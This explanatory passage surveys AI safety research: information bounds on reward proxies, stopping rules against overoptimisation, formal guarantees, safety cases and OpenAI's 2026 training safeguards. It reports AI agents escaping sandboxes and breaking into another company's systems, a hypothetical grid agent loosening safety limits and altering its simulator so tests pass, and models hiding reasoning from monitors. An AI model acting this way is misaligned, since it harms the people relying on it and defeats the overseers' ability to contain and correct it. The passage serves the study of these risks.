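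The mutual information $I(r^*; \hat r)$ measures how much the proxy $\hat r$ reduces uncertainty about the true reward $r^*$. If the agent builds the proxy from a $k$-bit message about the designer's preferences, then $I(r^*; \hat r)$ is at most $k$. For example, if a designer answers 1,000 two-option questions, and the choice of options did not depend on the designer's preferences, the proxy contains at most 1,000 bits of information about the true reward.

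Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing the agent with two baselines. The first is an uninformed policy, which uses no knowledge of the environment or the reward. For instance, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and stays there, which is useless but does little harm. The best average value of such a policy is $V_0$. The second baseline is an uninformed reward function, which a highly capable agent might pursue. A robot that maximised the output of an untrained network applied to its camera images might change the world beyond recognition. The best average value for this second baseline is $\bar V$, with a standard deviation of $\bar\sigma$, and Marklund and colleagues expect both to be close to zero.

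They call the agent's performance catastrophic if its average value is below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ and $V_0$. It is an assumption about the world, and not a result, that incompetence is much safer than competent pursuit of a random goal. The theorem is that an agent can reach the threshold only if

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

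Here $\mathrm{Bern}(x)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $x$. The attainability of an outcome is the probability that a capable agent aiming for it would succeed, averaged over the possible environments. The highest attainability of any outcome is $p$.

### Why the bits multiply

Marklund and colleagues explain the formula with a toy case. Suppose every outcome carries one of 1,000 labels, assigned at random, and only the outcomes with one label are attainable. The designer doesn't know which label, so $p$ is one in 1,000. One outcome in 100 is safe and worth 1, and the rest are worth 0.

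The agent picks the attainable outcome that the proxy ranks highest. An uninformed proxy ranks a safe outcome highest for about 1% of the labels. A proxy must do so for half of them to reach an average value of 0.5. The KL divergence between coins with these two probabilities is about 2.3 bits, and the designer must supply this much information for each label, or about 2,300 bits in total. If the designer knew which label was attainable, the bound would be only 2.3 bits.

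The KL factor is therefore the information needed to identify a safe outcome. Dividing by $p$ accounts for contingencies, since the designer must also identify a second safe outcome in case the first is unattainable, and so on.

Marklund and colleagues give the practical example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as well as it does now, and random changes to the code would probably never get past review. But suppose the agent is extremely capable and its reward depends on the number of outages and the results of simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that the code still passes the tests. The grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer who foresaw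 this could forbid it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to forbid one by one.

An outcome in this example is the whole future record of requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one such outcome might take terabytes. Any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable, so the designer might have to specify millions or billions of them, which would take millions or billions of terabytes.

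### How large the bound is

The formula gives much smaller numbers for many plausible-looking inputs. The following table uses a threshold of 0.5, and "baseline" means $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$:

| Baseline | Attainability $p$ | KL factor | Information required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | one in a billion | 0.03 bits | 3.7 megabytes |
| 0.01 | one in a billion | 2.3 bits | 291 megabytes |
| one in a million | one in a billion | 9.0 bits | 1.1 gigabytes |
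| $10^{-100}$ | one in a billion | 165 bits | 21 gigabytes |
| 0.01 | one in $10^{18}$ | 2.3 bits | 291 petabytes |

The second row is about 2.3 billion bits, which would fit on a memory stick but would be slow to collect from people one judgement at a time. If each comparison supplies at most one bit and takes ten seconds, 2.3 billion comparisons would take one person about 740 years without a break. Written instructions or records of human behaviour could supply information faster, though only part of their content concerns what people want.

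The baseline affects the bound much less than attainability does because it enters through a logarithm. Reducing the baseline from 0.01 to $10^{-100}$ multiplies the bound by only 71, whereas making outcomes a billion times less attainable multiplies the bound by a billion. Nobody has measured either quantity for a real system.

The terabytes in the coding example are also hard to get from the formula. The KL factor is roughly $V^\dagger$ times the number of bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, not the number needed to describe it in full. If one outcome in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough, however long the record of each outcome is. For the KL factor to reach one terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would need nearly five trillion zeros after the decimal point. A baseline that small is conceivable, since almost every terabyte-long string is noise and hardly any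 could be the log of a working grid. But a short rule could exclude the noise, and the theorem assumes that no such rule is available.

A threshold of 0.5 is also lenient. If outcomes are worth either 0 or 1, an agent that just meets it gets the bad outcome half the time. With a baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a billion, raising the threshold to 0.99 raises the bound to about 810 megabytes. This is only a lower bound, so a proxy with this much information may still be unsafe.

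### When one judgement covers many outcomes

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. Learning that a 60-minute blackout is bad would then give the agent no information about a 61-minute blackout. A person can normally rule out a vast number of outcomes by saying "avoid blackouts", but under this assumption they would have to list each one.

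Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second theorem that partly relaxes it. They divide the outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. The bound has the same form, except that $p$ is now the attainability of the most attainable cell. An agent that can't reach one outcome in a cell may be able to reach another, so the bound can be much lower.

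How much lower the bound is depends on whether the outcomes in a cell are attainable in the same environments. Suppose the KL factor is 2.3 bits, each cell contains a million outcomes, and each outcome is attainable in one environment in a million. If all the outcomes in a cell are attainable in the same environments, the agent can reach the cell in only one environment in a million, and the bound is 2.3 million bits. If they are attainable independently, the agent can reach at least one in about 63% of environments, and the bound falls to 3.7 bits.

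Marklund and colleagues argue that generalisation is unlikely to help much, but they support this with the case in which similar outcomes are equally attainable and the environment is deterministic. A broad goal such as keeping the lights on through the winter seems not to fit that case, because there are many ways to achieve it, and if one is blocked, another is probably open. But a cell containing all the outcomes that meet this goal would not have a single reward, because some of those winters would include damage that nobody had thought to mention. The bound therefore depends on how finely one has to divide outcomes before everything within a cell is equally acceptable.

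The theorem also requires that the attainable possibilities be unrelated to the designer's preferences, and that the designer know nothing about the actual environment when choosing the proxy. Real designers know a lot about where their systems will operate. The grid agent's designer, for example, can concentrate on outages and safety limits and ignore most of what could happen elsewhere. In the toy case, narrowing 1,000 possible labels to ten would reduce the bound from 2,300 bits to 23.

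### Optimising less

Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. But they note that developers often stop training early and then freeze the system's parameters, so a deployed system isn't explicitly maximising anything. It might still behave as if it were, and they leave the question of when frozen systems are safe to future work.

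The third theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, shows that weaker optimisation can make even a very poor proxy useful. Let $P_0$ be a random choice among the best uninformed policies. The agent chooses a distribution over policies, with a KL penalty for departing from $P_0$ like the one developers use when training language models. The optimisation pressure is $\lambda = 1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. However few bits the designer can send, some proxy and some positive $\lambda$ give an average value above $V_0$. The only condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value once the environment and the reward are fixed.

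The proof uses a proxy equal to $\eta r^*$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Making $\eta$ small makes the information as small as one likes. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, the average value rises at first at the rate

$$\eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi \sim P_0}\big(f^*(\pi)\big)\big]$$

where $f^*(\pi)$ is the true value of policy $\pi$ in the actual environment. Suppose there are two such policies, each leading to a single outcome, one worth 0.6 and the other 0.4, and nobody knows in advance which is which. The variance is 0.01, so with $\eta = 0.1$ the average value rises from 0.5 at a rate of 0.001 per unit of $\lambda$, although the proxy contains less than a thousandth of a bit. The gain can be this small, and the theorem provides no way to find the right $\lambda$.

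*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a stopping rule for ordinary Markov decision processes. It represents a policy as a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting less. A reward function is a list of the same length, and the policy's value is the sum of the products of matching entries. The lists for all possible policies form a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. Training moves through this solid in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. When training reaches a side, it must turn and move along that side, and the true reward may then start to fall.

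The rule needs an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, after removing the parts of each that can't affect how policies compare. An angle of zero means that both rank all policies identically. Training may continue as long as

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} \;\ge\; \sin\theta \cdot \|\hat R\|$$

where $\|\hat R\|$ is the length of the proxy vector. The condition ensures that the direction of movement is within 90° of every reward function that could be the true one.

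Suppose both vectors have length 1, and a side of the solid forces training to turn 60° away from the proxy. Each unit of distance then adds 0.5 to the proxy reward. If $\theta$ is 20°, $\sin\theta$ is 0.34, so training continues, and the true reward rises by at least $\cos 80°$, or 0.17, per unit. If $\theta$ is 45°, $\sin\theta$ is 0.71, so training stops. If training continued, the true reward could fall by 0.26 per unit, but it could also keep rising, in which case stopping loses some of the available reward.

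Karwowski and colleagues also measured how often excessive optimisation does harm. They mixed a true reward with a random one in ten different proportions and trained on each mixture in grids, trees and randomly generated environments. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell. One might expect a much higher rate from the argument about highly capable agents, but the environments were tiny and the rewards were random.

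The stopping rule also depends on information about the true reward. In a large environment, two unrelated reward functions are almost at right angles. At $\theta = 90°$, the rule allows training to continue only while it moves exactly in the direction of the proxy, so training must stop at the first turn. A designer who wants to train further needs evidence that $\theta$ is smaller.

### Correcting the reward along the way

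The information bound assumes that the designer fixes the proxy in advance. A designer who can wait until the agent has explored its environment doesn't have to plan for every contingency. In the toy case, the reward function might need only 2.3 bits instead of 2,300 once the designer and the agent both know which label is attainable. Marklund and colleagues propose that the agent keep learning what people want from feedback on its actions, questions about outcomes it is unsure of, and the environment. Their theorem doesn't cover such an agent, and they leave open when continued learning would prevent a catastrophe.

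In their model, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let a person replace the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, this doesn't help, because the robot could destroy any amount of community well-being in the first interval for a tiny increase in revenue. The only way to guarantee against a loss is to switch the robot off immediately.

They therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces an omitted attribute only as far as its gains on the proxy require. The person builds the proxy from the $J$ attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. In the recommendation example, with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, these are revenue and engagement. Small steps that raise the proxy then always raise true utility, until the most valuable omitted attribute matters as much as the ones in the proxy. That happens when all four values reach 5, which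 is also the best possible state. The robot must move slowly enough for the person to notice and stop it there, and it must not interfere with the person's ability to do so.

Repeated corrections lead to the best state in general if the robot can also hold every omitted attribute constant, utility is concave, and the resource constraint is convex. At each step, the person puts the most and the least valuable attributes into the proxy. In the example, the robot might first trade diversity for revenue, moving both to 5, and then trade well-being for engagement.

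The robot must then avoid affecting attributes that its reward never mentions, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe as a hard problem in itself. The person also has to compare the importance of all the attributes, including those the proxy omits, so corrections can't protect a vase its owner has never thought about.

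## Proofs and safety arguments for deployed systems

A designer who can't write a complete reward function can still require proof that a system stays within a few stated limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending this requirement from small control tasks to AI in general. The paper defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier certifies that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

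A shield combines all three on a small scale. The framework doesn't restrict how developers build the AI itself, so a neural network that nobody understands can qualify if the verifier can establish what it will do. David Dalrymple, the first author, works at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, where he designed a research programme called Safeguarded AI around the same idea.

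Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a system's safety. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safety precautions within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison somewhat understates the difficulty of making AI safe, since an AI system, unlike a bridge, can search for weaknesses in its own design.

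### Grades of strength

Each part can be stronger or weaker. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10:

| Part | Low grades | Middle grades | High grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, or a black-box simulator | Causal models that experts have audited | Models proved to agree with the laws of physics |
| Specification | Human judges, or plain-language rules that an AI interprets | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | A formal account of everything people might want |
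| Verifier | Ad hoc or standard tests | Automated searches for failures | A sound bound on the probability of failure |

At the highest grade of world model, a proof needs no model because the specification holds in every possible world. For example, a proof that a program never prints a stored password needs no model of the people who use it. A single system can also mix grades, with a precise model of its sensors and a looser one of its users.

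"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for a verifier of grade 8 or above for strong guarantees. A grade 7 verifier would cover every possible input if it ran forever, but if it stopped after a week, nobody could tell how much was left to cover. At grade 8, a formula gives the amount left. At grade 9, the true probability of failure never exceeds the stated bound, and at grade 10, people can also read and check the proof.

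They also require a specification that the system can satisfy completely, such as "spill at most one cup in 100". Once a robot has met that limit, it has no reason to optimise further. "Spill as little as possible" doesn't qualify, because the robot could always do slightly better by taking more drastic measures.

The hardest condition to meet is that the world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and overestimate the danger where it can't be exact. Any remaining error weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe for $n$ steps is actually safe with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $\epsilon$ is 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps.

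### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories can order custom DNA, and some sequences could help someone make a pathogen. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and count this among the tasks simple enough to attempt soon.

In the simplest version, the specification is a fixed list of forbidden sequences. The world model only has to describe how the synthesis machine turns instructions into molecules. The verifier must prove that the control program compares every order with the list before synthesis starts, and that no command can reach the hardware by another path. This is ordinary engineering, and a person could check the proof. But the machine will still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

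A more ambitious version forbids any sequence that could be used to harm human health. The world model must relate molecular structure to disease, and an AI must show that the risk of each order is below a conservative limit. Suppose the limit is one in a million. The machine fills a routine order if the AI can use the model to show that the risk is at most one in five million. It refuses an unusual order if the AI can only show that the risk is below one in 1,000, even though the sequence may be a harmless vaccine component.

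The logic is no harder in the second version, but the guarantee now depends on how well anyone can predict disease from a sequence. Dalrymple and colleagues give eight examples of this kind, from translating code to stabilising the climate, but each is a sketch of a few lines and none is a working system.

### Certificates for neural policies

The simple DNA machine runs ordinary code. When a neural network chooses the actions, reading it is little help, because it consists of thousands or billions of numbers. A designer can instead train a second function that certifies the first. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, use a reach-avoid supermartingale, which gives each state a score $V$ that meets four conditions:

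- $V$ is never negative.
- $V$ is at most 1 wherever the system can start.
- $V$ is at least $\lambda$ in every unsafe state, for some $\lambda > 1$.
- Outside the target, wherever $V$ is at most $\lambda$, it falls on average by at least a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ at each step.

Suppose a robot starts two cells from its charging dock, with a stairwell four cells behind it. At each step it moves one cell towards the dock with probability 0.9 and slips one cell back with probability 0.1. Let $V$ triple with each cell:

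| Cells from the dock | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (stairwell) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $V$ | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |

From the third cell, the expected next value is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 9 = 1.8$, down from 3. By the same calculation, $V$ drops by 40% on average from every cell between the dock and the stairwell. Ville's inequality, which also underlies the Bayesian guardrail, then limits the chance that $V$ ever climbs from 1 to 81 to at most 1 in 81. The robot can't wander forever, because $V$ keeps dropping on average and can't go below zero. It therefore reaches the dock without falling with probability at least 80/81, or about 98.8%.

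Žikelić and colleagues use the proportional decrease in $V$ to prove a tighter bound. The robot needs at least four steps to reach the stairwell, and each step multiplies $V$ by 0.6 on average, so the chance that the robot falls is at most $0.6^4/81$, or 0.16%. The actual chance is about 0.015%.

The improvement matters for longer tasks. The method splits an instruction such as "reach the kitchen, then either exit, and avoid the stairs throughout" into separate legs and trains a policy and a certificate for each. The success probabilities of the legs multiply, so over ten legs like the robot's, the first bound guarantees at least an 88% chance of success and the second at least 98%.

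In a real control task, the state varies continuously, so nobody can check the conditions at every point. A verifier can instead check them on a grid, with a safety margin large enough to cover the points in between. This works only if the state space is bounded and the system's response can't change too abruptly between nearby points. Žikelić and colleagues make both assumptions. The number of checks grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 grid points along each dimension, a two-dimensional system needs 10,000 checks and a ten-dimensional one needs $10^{20}$.

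The prototype controlled a simulated system with random disturbances in a nine-room environment. Earlier methods for verifying combinations of neural policies worked only on systems without randomness, and one also required linear dynamics. This is progress, but the method is still far from covering a language model with access to a computer, because the proof needs a dynamics function and nobody has one for such a system.

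Because the verifier knows the dynamics, these certificates can settle whether a system will avoid an accident forever with a given probability. No fixed amount of data could settle that in the example of the two bridges. If the floor turned out to be wet and the robot slipped back 60% of the time, it would fall down the stairs with a probability of about 61%, even though the certificate would still be a correct proof about the dry floor.

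### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the physical and social world is too complicated to model accurately enough for a proof. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. Second, if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then accurate prediction is possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit.

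The second reply is weaker than it looks, because an AI planning a break-in needs an accurate model of only one route into the building, whereas the verifier needs a model that is accurate about everything the AI might do. The third is correct, but an explicit assumption can still be false. Anthropic has published sketches of safety arguments for its own models, but it thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible.

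People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of possible behaviours for each person, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. A coffee robot that must never scald anyone would then have to be safe around a person who might run into its arm at any moment, so it might have to stand still. If the designer assumed that nobody in the kitchen moves faster than a brisk walk, the robot could make coffee, but the proof would not cover a child running in.

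Hardware can also undermine guarantees proved about software. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have compromised formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the machines. For instance, repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip in rapid succession can flip bits in the next row, which a proof about the program does not cover. They describe a proposal to verify systems from the chips upwards, with sensors and processors that detect tampering and erase their own secret keys.

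Designers can be wrong even about an environment they built. In 2026, AI agents reached external systems from tests and training runs that their developers had meant to isolate.

One precaution is to check the model's assumptions while the system runs. For example, a self-driving car could have monitors that check whether conditions still match those in the proof. If they don't, a backup system would take over with fewer safety rules and weaker assumptions. This helps with changes that a monitor can detect, such as heavy snow, but not with something that neither the model nor the monitor represents.

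### Undecidability and the cost of proof

A second objection is that, by Rice's theorem, no program can determine for every other program whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. Suppose a robot's program searches for a counterexample to an unsolved mathematical conjecture and breaks a vase if it finds one. Anyone who could determine whether the vase is safe would have settled the conjecture. A verifier that worked for all programs could settle many such conjectures this way.

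But a designer only has to verify the program that will control the robot. The verifier can return "proved safe" or "don't know", and the designer can reject every program that gets a "don't know", including the vase-breaking search. The calculation for the corridor shield always finishes because the corridor has finitely many cells. Undecidability means that any verifier will reject some safe systems, which may be a serious loss if those are the useful ones.

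A more practical obstacle is the effort required. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that strong guarantees take a great deal of specialised work, even for fairly simple properties of software, and they hope that AI can do most of it. Nobody would have to trust the AI that found a proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and humans can write a checker in a few hundred lines of code.

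One proposal is to train the proof-finding AI only on mathematics and computer science and let it interact only with a theorem prover, so that it never learns to influence people. This assumes that the developers can keep a capable system isolated. Another option is to use AI to write conventional software that replaces the neural network, and then verify that software. This would avoid having to analyse the network, provided that conventional software can do the job.

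### Harm that resists a formula

A requirement such as "the chatbot must never give harmful advice" is hard to specify precisely, because whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the person who takes it, and people disagree about borderline cases. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, would be open to reward hacking.

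The usual response is to prove narrower properties. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with proofs that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials, or that AI chips work only in permitted places or stop working after a set time. They also point out that a whole system can be easier to specify than its components. For example, nobody has formally defined what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but it is possible to state formally that a car must not hit one.

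Narrow proofs are worth having. A chip that provably stops working after a month would limit an AI whatever its goals were, as long as the proof covered the physical chip. Proofs about broader behaviour can still miss some harms. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a specification for a household robot that lists cleaning, fetching and organising and requires that no harm come to humans, but it doesn't mention vases, so a robot could meet it and still break one.

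### Arguments from evidence

Companies that deploy large models can't wait for these proofs. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends safety cases, the structured arguments that aviation and nuclear power already rely on. A safety case can include proofs, test results, engineering analysis and expert judgement. Anthropic suggests that a safety case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe, and expects that a full one could run to hundreds of pages.

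*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument a developer can make about a system: that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, and that credible AI advisers have judged it safe. The first kind stops working as systems improve. A company that has relied on a chatbot's inability to write working malware needs a new argument once the chatbot can write it.

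*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows what an argument for trustworthiness would have to establish. In debate training, AI systems argue against each other and a judge rewards the more convincing side, in the hope that honest answers are easier to defend. The sketch rests on four claims:

1. The system has become good at debate.
2. A system that is good at debate is mostly honest.
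3. It won't become much less honest during deployment.
4. Its use can tolerate some errors.

Developers could test the first claim directly. The second requires a theory of why honesty wins, the third requires a forecast about continued training, and the fourth requires knowledge of the setting. The sketch identifies open research problems. Because the argument depends on all four claims, their uncertainties also add up. If each claim is 95% likely to be true, the probability that all four are true could be as low as 80%.

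### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes a real safety case as an aspiration, because new levels of capability bring new complexity that makes aviation's rigour hard to match. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

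On the technical side, developers should repair training tasks that reward cheating, keep models in secure sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), and monitor what the models do. They should also hide each model's written reasoning from the automated graders that reward the model, so that training doesn't teach it to conceal its plans from monitors. The run should pause automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

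According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the organisational rules require someone from another team to look for flaws in the safety argument and write a dissent, to which the training team must reply. Several senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Those in charge of a run are held accountable for its safety in their performance reviews.

OpenAI offers no proof that a model trained in this way will be safe, and relies mostly on argument instead. It is plausible that a model learns to cheat less if training never rewards cheating, and that a written dissent catches errors a team has missed, but OpenAI gives no bound for either claim.

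OpenAI has measured how quickly its monitoring system raises alerts. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed records of a July escape through its new monitors. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into another company's systems. When a model in training reached the internet in September, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

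These figures are useful, but they are weak evidence of how often the monitors miss something. Even if we treat the two cases as independent tests, two detections out of two are compatible at 95% confidence with a miss rate of up to 78%. The replay is also an easy test, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the escape and knew what it had to detect. Any escape that the monitors and everyone else missed would not appear in the count. In both cases the alert came after the model had got out, so the measurements support a claim about limiting damage, not about containment.

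Several layers protect much better if they fail independently. If a sandbox, a monitor and alignment training each failed once in 1,000 runs, all three would then fail together once in a billion. But a model that has learned to pursue a goal by any available means may both look for gaps in the sandbox and hide its reasoning from the monitor. If one run in 10,000 produced a model that could defeat all three layers, the risk would be 100,000 times the estimate that assumes independence.

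OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) similarly states that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone and cannot yet rely fully on alignment. By that time, OpenAI had introduced safety cases as part of its process. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and uses strong models to attack its own sandboxes. Pre-deployment tests can also miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how employees' use of a long-running model revealed failures that existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests, which will detect those failures next time but not necessarily others.

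In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI commentator thezvi calls the guidelines a great improvement on current practice but doubts that meeting all of them would be enough for a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is that they ask developers to enumerate the remaining risks. He also wants attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up, which would provide more data for a safety case than successful escapes alone.

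Outsiders must also be able to check the safety argument. In December 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed common standards under which a company would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass each agreed level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). For the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI wants to define the levels mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.
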